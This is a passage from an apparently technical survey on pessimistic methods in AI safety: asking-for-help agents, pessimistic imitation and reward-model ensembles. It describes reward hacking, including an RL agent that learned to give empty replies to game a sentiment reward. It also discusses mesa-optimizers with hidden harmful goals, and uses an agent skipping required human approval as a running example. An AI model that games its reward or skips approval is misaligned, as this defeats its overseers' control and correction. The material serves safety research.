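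The slack is also hard to set. A model that needs 20 extra bits and fits the records perfectly has a total loss 20 bits above the best. Over a million records, that is 0.00002 bits per record, which is probably too small a difference to control when training a neural network. If designers allow 0.001 bits per record instead, the adversary can use 1,000 extra bits, enough to invent an elaborate disaster for almost any action, including a request for approval.

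Cohen acknowledges that an agent cannot act if the adversary has a plausible story about how every action ends badly. More data on actions that turned out fine would rule out some of those stories, and designers could limit the pessimism to particular questions, such as whether a statement is a lie. Cohen also argues that an overly pessimistic agent fails gracefully, because it does too little. That is true if doing nothing is safe and people leave the setting alone. But the obvious remedy for a useless agent is to reduce the slack until it starts to act, and designers could not tell from its behavior when they had gone below the level that kept it from the workaround.

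## Asking for help and imitating only what is certain

An agent that estimates values pessimistically takes the action with the highest estimate, so it acts even when all the estimates are poor. If every estimate is zero, this rule can't choose between seeking approval, skipping it and doing nothing. Doing nothing isn't a safe default if the agent is halfway through moving a database. Cohen and Hutter's agent lets its mentor choose when all the estimates are zero. Mentors have limited time, so it matters how often an agent has to ask.

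### Asking rarely is fatal in the worst case

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent that faces $T$ decisions. At each one it sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who demonstrates what the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all $T$ steps, and the agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and its own:

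$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes these payoffs, because in practice one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

To use an answer in a new situation, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalization:

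$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

If the agent is at $x$ and copies what the mentor did at $x'$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

Even with this assumption, an agent's worst-case regret in the general case goes to 1 if the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero as $T$ grows. This means that in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is certain to avoid one.

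In the proof, the possible inputs are divided into many small sections, and a coin flip for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The agent therefore learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, and the agent asks 1,000 times. Local generalization keeps the average chance that a mistake causes a catastrophe down to 1 in 40,000. But at least 9,000 sections never get an answer, so the agent has to guess in them and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of getting through all the steps without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

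### When a mentor can be learned

The mentor in that construction follows no pattern. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that regret and the rate of asking can both go to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The agent has to know the class, which must meet one of two conditions:

- Its Littlestone dimension is finite. This number limits how many mistakes even the most awkward sequence of inputs can force on a good learner.
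- Its VC dimension is finite and the inputs are "smooth". The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every combination of actions. Smoothness means that inputs cannot concentrate too heavily in a small region.

Suppose the mentor seeks approval for every change above a certain size, and the agent doesn't know the cutoff. The VC dimension of such rules is 1, because none of them requires approval for the smaller of two changes but not the larger. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep picking changes closer and closer to the cutoff. Since the VC dimension is finite, the agent can still learn the rule if the sizes of the changes vary smoothly.

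The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight on each candidate policy, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of policies whose answers were wrong. This limits the number of mistakes. The second compares the current input with earlier inputs at which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. If none is close enough, the agent asks the mentor. This limits how bad each mistake can be.

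The comparison directly protects against a workaround such as skipping approval. If the mentor has never skipped approval, no earlier input supports skipping it, so the agent asks for help whenever it is inclined to skip, without needing to estimate the reward for doing so. But if the mentor has skipped approval for one small change, the agent may do the same for changes that look similar.

### Environments where mistakes are permanent

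In that model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment where some states are impossible to leave. The agent gets one attempt with no resets, and may never see the same state twice.

They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent ruins its prospects on the first step, the loss counts at every later step. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee is weaker, because it compares the two from the agent's current situation. Under the same learnability conditions, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both go to zero.

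The proof splits the shortfall into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. Local generalization now requires that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state lead to nearly the same distribution of next states. The total shortfall in reward is then at most about $T$ times the regret in a matching catastrophe problem. Since that regret goes to zero, the average shortfall does too.

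The agent's rate of asking for help falls slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Over a million steps, the agent would ask on about 3 percent of steps if $n=1$, 53 percent if $n=10$ and 93 percent if $n=100$. With ten dimensions, the rate falls to 10 percent only after $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could help a lot, since their agent begins with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space by asking.

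### What makes two situations similar

This approach assumes that situations the agent represents as close together carry similar risks. Plaut and colleagues use the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would violate the assumption, and a better encoding would have to place the two spots far apart. In the approval case, one edit might go to a test server and an identical edit to a live one. An agent that compares only the edits will treat the mentor's decision about one as a guide to the other.

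The agent must measure exactly how far the current state is from the relevant earlier ones, though it does not need to know $L$ or have the right encoding written out. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has, and Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Still, some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Without one, a single wrong action could be fatal however familiar the situation looked, and they show that no agent can avoid all mistakes while asking rarely, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

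### The pessimistic imitator

An agent can also detect unfamiliar situations by checking whether its plausible hypotheses disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply this to an agent that has no reward and only tries to act as a demonstrator would. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, it keeps a weighted list of models of the person it learns from. It takes seriously every model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it:

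$$\pi^i(a\mid h) = \min_{\pi'\in\Pi^\alpha_h}\pi'(a\mid h),$$

where $h$ is the history and $\Pi^\alpha_h$ is the set of plausible models. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose three models of the demonstrator are plausible:

| | Seek approval | Skip approval | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
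| Model A | 90% | 10% | |
| Model B | 98% | 2% | |
| Model C | 100% | 0% | |
| Imitator | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The imitator never skips approval by itself, because one plausible model rules it out. If model A is correct, the demonstrator skips approval 10 percent of the times the imitator asks for help, so approval is skipped 1 percent of the time overall, compared with 10 percent if the demonstrator made every decision.

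If C is correct, the demonstrator always seeks approval and the other models' weights fall. With equal starting weights and $\alpha=0.01$, model A drops out after 41 answers, or about 410 decisions. The imitator then asks only 2 percent of the time, so model B drops out after another 187 answers, or roughly 9,350 decisions. From then on, the imitator always seeks approval without asking. But if the demonstrator skips approval even once before then, C is eliminated, and the imitator will then skip approval 2 percent of the time on its own.

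Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. In the example this is 97 percent. They also bound the expected sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. The bound is very loose. In the example, it would allow the imitator to ask at every step for 168 million steps, though it needs only 228 answers.

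Another theorem limits how likely the imitator is to cause events that the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause, but the limit shrinks only with the cube of a logarithm. With the same numbers and 1,000 steps, the limit is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability under one in $10^{10{,}000}$. The protection is much stronger against actions the demonstrator would *never* take. The true model gives such an action a probability of zero, so the imitator does too, as long as the true model is in the plausible set.

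Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's simulation worked far better than the bounds suggest. An imitator learned to make restaurant recommendations for three clients, who would quit if the evidence reached 100 to 1 that their recommendations were coming from the wrong distribution. It had about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs. The models included the true demonstrator, as the theorems require, but the researchers call this assumption infeasible in many real settings. Designers also have to set $\alpha$ well below $w$, and they usually don't know $w$.

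The post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents the imitator as a defense against mesa-optimizers, learned models with goals of their own. Such a model might predict the demonstrator perfectly for years and then assign a high probability to a harmful action. Under the minimum rule, it cannot raise the imitator's probability of taking that action above what the true model assigns. It can only lower the imitator's action probabilities, which leads the imitator to ask for help.

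### Staying close to an ordinary imitator

An imitator can also restrain an agent that pursues reward. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning commonly penalize the model for departing from a base policy that predicts human text. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which many offline methods also use as a penalty. It is the average of $\ln(\pi/\beta)$ over the actions of the trained policy $\pi$, where $\beta$ is now the base policy, and its unit is the nat. Making a behavior certain when the base policy gives it a probability of $p$ takes a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ nats, so 10 nats are enough to make a behavior certain if its base probability is 1 in 22,000, and 20 nats are enough if it is 1 in 485 million.

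Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this restraint becomes unreliable when the base policy is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages over its models of the people it imitates. Even if the imitator is good, the agent may end up far from those people. Suppose the people never skip approval, but the imitator gives some weight to models in which they do, and so skips it 1 percent of the time. An agent that also skips it 1 percent of the time is at zero distance from the imitator but at infinite distance from the people.

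Their main theorem is about what happens after an unprecedented event $E$. For an imitator $\xi$ that considers every computable policy and favors those with short programs, there is a policy $\pi$ with nearly the highest achievable value whose total divergence from then on satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \le K(E)+K(U)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d \quad\text{bits}.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the agent's utility function, and $v$ is the value the agent aims for. $\xi(h)$ is the probability the predictor gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

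To prove this, they pair each model of the demonstrator with a variant that behaves identically until $E$ happens and maximizes $U$ afterward. The variant starts with less weight than the original model, but, as in Cohen and Hutter's proof about precedents, observations before $E$ cannot reduce its relative weight. The strange model protected people in that proof because the agent assumed the worst case. Here the imitator averages over its models, so it assigns some probability to maximizing $U$ after $E$, which the agent can exploit.

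Suppose a new reviewer joins, and the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to models in which the demonstrator always skips approval from then on. The agent can then skip approval on the next thousand tasks and use at most 13.8 nats of its budget. If the imitator gave every skip an independent 2 percent chance, the same behavior would use about 3,900 nats. The first total is so low because the imitator treats the agent's earlier skips as evidence about what the demonstrator would do, and soon assigns a high probability to further skips. An agent can also save its budget by behaving normally until something simple and new happens.

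More training data does little to close this gap, because the length of the description of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose the pessimistic imitator as the base policy. If the true model is in the plausible set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Any KL budget measured against it is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured against the demonstrator. With equal weights on the three models in the earlier table, an ordinary imitator gives skipping approval a probability of 4 percent, so the first skip costs 3.2 nats. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero, so no finite budget is enough. Sometimes no policy at all will fit the budget, and the agent must then be able to ask for help instead of acting. (Other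 methods apply the pessimism to the estimated reward instead.)

### The silent teacher

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from Mistral. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the Mixtral base model served as both the student and the agent's base policy. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. The researchers built the agent to keep its total divergence from the base policy within a budget of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), rather than penalizing it for diverging.

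With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, which earned 0.5 because an empty reply counted as neutral. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. It used most of its budget on the first few empty replies, after which the base model predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher gave empty replies only part of the time. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

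GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats vs. base model | 11.3% vs. 88.7% | 4.0% vs. 96.0% |
| 10 nats vs. base model | 15.3% vs. 84.7% | 29.0% vs. 71.0% |
| 20 nats vs. 10 nats | 17.7% vs. 82.3% | 14.3% vs. 85.7% |

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a small budget to switch an imitator into a simple behavior that people would rarely show. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. But the teacher did not have to get around a restriction or wait for an unprecedented event, and high reward was not what made silence simple, although the theorem relies on that link. The ratings were also low partly because the reward was already a poor measure of teaching. Above all, the experiment did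 not include a pessimistic imitator, so it provides evidence of the problem but does not test the proposed solution.

### Versions that can run

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues leave open how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a manageable amount of computation. The obvious approach is to train several imitators and take the lowest probability any of them gives. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility.

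Work since then seems to have produced relatives of the imitator rather than a faithful version. The closest is a method by Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, which combines $k$ existing models, of which at least $s$ are safe, without knowing which ones. It picks a model at random, draws an output $y$ from it and accepts that output with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities of } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities of } y}.$$

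The algorithm abstains if it has accepted no output after $R$ attempts. Its chance of producing an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models, and this bound holds for any definition of "unsafe".

With $s=1$ and $R=1$, the three models in the approval example give the same probabilities as the pessimistic imitator, with 90 percent for seeking approval, zero for skipping it, and 10 percent for abstaining. With $s=2$, they give 94, 1 and 5 percent. Unlike the imitator, this method learns nothing when it abstains, and it has no demonstrator to take over.

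Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image model with 30 prompts. One of three image sources secretly encoded a made-up credit card number in every picture, so choosing a source at random would produce such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $s=2$ never produced one, and its rate of abstaining fell from 37 percent with one attempt to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12 percent. The test was also easy, because the unsafe source assigned probability 1 to its own images and zero to all others.

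Ordinary language models are a harder case because even safe ones may rarely assign similar probabilities to the same long text, which would make the method abstain nearly every time. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap when there are few possible answers, as in a yes-or-no decision. Whether to seek approval is such a decision, but a plan of many steps is not. They leave repeated interactions to future work. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), also requires the system to always retain some possibility of eventually giving a usable answer, even a risky one.

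Two other recent methods each address part of the problem. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for setting error margins, to control when an imitator asks an expert. It assumes that the imitator repeats the task in separate episodes, so it does not deal with permanent mistakes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a guardrail that would estimate, at run time, an upper bound on the probability that an action violates a safety specification. This approach keeps the worst-case reasoning but, unlike the pessimistic imitator, needs people to specify the harm in advance.

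## Pessimism about the reward, including in language models

An agent can know exactly what an action does without knowing how to score it. The approval agent may be certain that skipping approval puts an unreviewed file on the server, and uncertain only about whether its designers would mind. If the reward they wrote doesn't cover skipping, an agent that takes the reward literally has no reason to avoid skipping. Pessimism about the effects of skipping doesn't help, because the agent already knows those effects.

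### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has in mind only maps with dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward does not penalize, and if it follows the reward literally, it may drive through the lava.

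Inverse reward design works backward from the written reward to the rewards Alice might have meant. Suppose the true reward of a path $\xi$ is $w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ counts features such as steps on grass and $w^*$ gives each feature a weight. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write the weights $\tilde w$ if a robot that follows them on the training map $\tilde M$ does well by her true weights:

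$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \tilde w,\tilde M\big]\big).$$

Here $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. No path on the training map touches lava, so the true weight on lava doesn't affect the reward she writes. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from it, and a heavy penalty remains as plausible as before.

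The robot draws a sample of weights that fit the evidence and takes the path with the best worst-case score:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{w\in\{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

Some of the sampled weights penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. An approval agent would avoid skipping for the same reason if its designers had written the reward for an environment where skipping was impossible.

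A second experiment models a reward that an agent can game. The robot has two sensors that always agree on the training map. On the test map, some cells look like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A literal robot may head for these cells. The robot that uses inverse reward design goes to a target that both sensors recognize, because it cannot tell which sensor Alice meant the reward to depend on.

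Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the method reliably avoided both problems when the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It also worked when the robot saw only 50 raw numbers per cell, with no purpose-built lava detector. It did much worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target. Such a classifier will label some lava cells as targets, which removes most of the information the robot needs.

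Worst-case planning over rewards also depends on the reference point used to measure them. Suppose approval is worth 0.70 and skipping is worth between 0.20 and 0.95. A max-min agent seeks approval. If the designers instead measure every reward relative to skipping, then skipping is worth 0 and approval is worth between −0.25 and 0.50, so the agent skips even though its beliefs haven't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the robot's average behavior on the training map, but they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

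The robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if Alice had not thought of one, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward.

### How a language model exploits a reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons instead. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard formula for the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

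$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, usually with a KL penalty.

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. The optimizer's curse applies to this choice too. As N grows, the true quality of the chosen answer often rises at first and then falls, while its score keeps rising. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that, under common conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as N increases. If it rises and then falls, developers can use the N at the peak, but they need some measurements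 of true quality to find it.

### Several reward models instead of one

Pessimism offers a remedy that doesn't require finding the peak. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models and compared three ways to combine their scores for an answer: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance.

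The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels, most with 44 million parameters. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people. They then used the large model to score the answers that the small models had rated highest.

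In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, true quality did not decline under either the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty. With clean labels, these two rules and the plain average all ended about 30 percent above the average result for a single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was as high as 75 percent, but quality eventually declined under the plain average.

The decline was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic rules reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times larger, which did noticeably lower performance. Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five reward models' scores for the language model's answers. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold during training on the average score, but only by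 about 20 percent under the variance penalty. A language model that maximizes the average therefore drifts toward answers on which the reward models disagree.

Reward models trained on comparisons also have no fixed zero, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding any constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt fits the data equally well. If the constant differs between models, the lowest of their scores is not meaningful. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, address this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

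### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat the reward for an answer as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$, and replace it with

$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is Hansen and Sargent's penalized worst case, applied to the reward, with $\beta$ in the place of $\theta$. A very large $\beta$ gives the average score, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. In between, the expression expands into a series that begins

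$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \dots,$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma^2$ the variance. Cutting the series off after these two terms gives the variance penalty, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The cut loses nothing if $p$ is a normal distribution.

Suppose a user asks how to publish a file quickly, and one answer recommends skipping approval. Three reward models score it at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their average is 0.60 and their variance is 0.19. (Hahami and colleagues divide the squared deviations by the number of models minus one. Coste and colleagues divide by the number of models, which would give 0.13.)

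| $\beta$ | Full formula | Average minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | −0.35 |
| Close to 0 | 0.10 | Falls without limit |

If all three models give 0.50 to an answer that recommends seeking approval, the full formula scores that answer above the risky one when $\beta$ is below about 0.68. Changing both minus signs to plus signs makes the formula optimistic, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it scores the risky answer at 0.70.

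When $\beta$ is below 0.19, the variance penalty scores the answer lower than any of the three models does. No weighted average of the three scores could be that low. Variance penalties had the same flaw in the coin toss between 0 and 1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few models provide little information about the rest of the distribution. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical error of about 70 percent for five models.

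Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the same $\beta$ here as for the KL penalty, so that developers have one fewer number to tune. That could make the agent extremely cautious. Coste and colleagues' KL penalty of 0.01 would imply $\lambda = 50$, whereas they used values such as 0.1 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 50$, the risky answer would score −8.9. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. Their paper is a derivation and reports no experiments.

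### Choosing among many sampled answers

Developers can also apply pessimism without changing the reward model or estimating its uncertainty. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from a reward model with a typical error of $\varepsilon$ on answers that the language model ordinarily gives. Let $C$ be the coverage of some better policy $\pi^*$, here the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the answers $\pi^*$ would give, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original language model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most roughly

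$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because a larger sample also contains more rare answers, and the reward model's average error is a poor guide to its error on them.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1, and the rest correctly score 0.70. The typical error is only 0.01, but best-of-N returns the worthless answer about 1 percent of the time with 100 samples, 10 percent with 1,000 and 63 percent with 10,000.

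Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to draw each answer with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\Big\{\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta},\,0\Big\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates $\lambda(x)$ from a sample of answers. It then goes through the answers one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts.

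This distribution maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence from the original model. The divergence equals half of CQL's quantity $D$, so it heavily penalizes turning a rare answer into a common one. With $\beta = 0.01$, the sampler makes the worthless answer 31 times as likely as it was under the original model and returns it 0.3 percent of the time, however many samples it draws. Under a KL penalty with the same coefficient, the answer's odds rise by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, and it is returned almost every time.

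Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen $\beta$, the shortfall is at most about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. Best-of-N can have a shortfall of about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ even with the ideal N. Ignoring constants, that is nearly five times as large when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of InferenceTimePessimism depended on the reward model. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, and 8,192 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-N with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the original model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences across tasks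 were not statistically significant, even though they reported results for the best $\beta$ in each case.

### Penalizing answers that look unfamiliar

The chi-squared penalty treats good and bad rare answers alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives each answer its own penalty. The method trains a second network on typical answers to predict the numbers that a reward model computes internally when it reads them. It then subtracts the squared prediction error from each answer's score, because a large error probably means the answer is unlike those the second network was trained on. Researchers have long used the same kind of error as a bonus to make agents explore.

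Yu and colleagues trained the second network on answers that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, gave to the training questions of GSM8K. This training did not require labels showing which answers were correct. They tested selection on new GSM8K questions, on harder math problems (MATH-500) and on a set of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard), with up to 512 samples per question. The table shows the best accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512.

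| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, though accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak. Yu and colleagues' headline gain of 15.5 percent is measured from the reward model's result at 512 samples to their own method's peak. At 512 samples for both, the gain is about 13 percent. On the other two test sets, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer. Pessimism helped there mainly by counteracting reward model scores that had become misleading.

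In this experiment, how familiar an answer seemed depended partly on its format. In one example, a long, wrong answer without the required final line ranked first of 1,000 by reward alone and 996th after the penalty. A short, correct answer in the required format went from 976th to first. The penalty works when unusual answers tend to be bad. A wrong or harmful answer in the usual format would probably receive a much smaller penalty.

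The second network also must not predict too well. A larger version predicted the reward model's internal numbers more accurately than a simpler one but selected worse answers, with 80.2 percent accuracy at 512 samples compared with 82.2 percent. Yu and colleagues explain that a network that is too good at prediction also predicts well on unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones. They expect the method to work on safety tasks too but did not test it on any.

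Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also report that answers that exploit a reward model are outliers in its internal representation. However, such answers need not resemble an agent's workarounds.

### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble detects an error only if its members disagree about it. If all three reward models had given 0.9 to the answer that recommends skipping approval, its average, lowest and variance-penalized scores would all be 0.9.

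Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models disagree. At each model size, they pretrained five copies of a language model from different random starting points and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They diverged on answers produced by an optimized language model, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Two reward models from different runs chose different best answers from a set of 16 more than half the time.

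Ensembles with separately pretrained members therefore worked better than ensembles that shared one pretrained model, and both worked better than a single reward model. Neither kind of ensemble stopped every exploit. Language models trained on these ensembles still wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models had learned to favor these features.

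Suppose each model's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a part of its own with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score is then typically wrong by about 0.3, but the lowest score is only about 0.12 below the average with five models and about 0.25 below with a hundred. Adding models gives more information only about the errors they do not share.

This may explain why Coste and colleagues found that ensembles "practically" eliminated the problem. Their reward models shared the same pretraining and data, but a single model had supplied the labels and the added noise was random, so much of the error probably differed between them. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments, which reflect consistent habits that every reward model can learn.

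Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states the underlying assumption that a bound on the expected error in the reward rises with disagreement among models and among human raters. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer exploits in simulated environments with artificial raters. The assumption fails when the models and raters share an error, because that error can be large while disagreement is close to zero.

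Efforts to make ensembles more efficient may make this worse. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model because ensembles need extra memory and computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes members that share most of one network and differ only in a final layer. If members' diversity comes from separate pretraining, these members have even more errors in common. For combining scores, *Scalable Ensembling* prefers taking the lowest, which Eisenstein and colleagues found inferior to the alternatives they tried.

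### Use at leading laboratories

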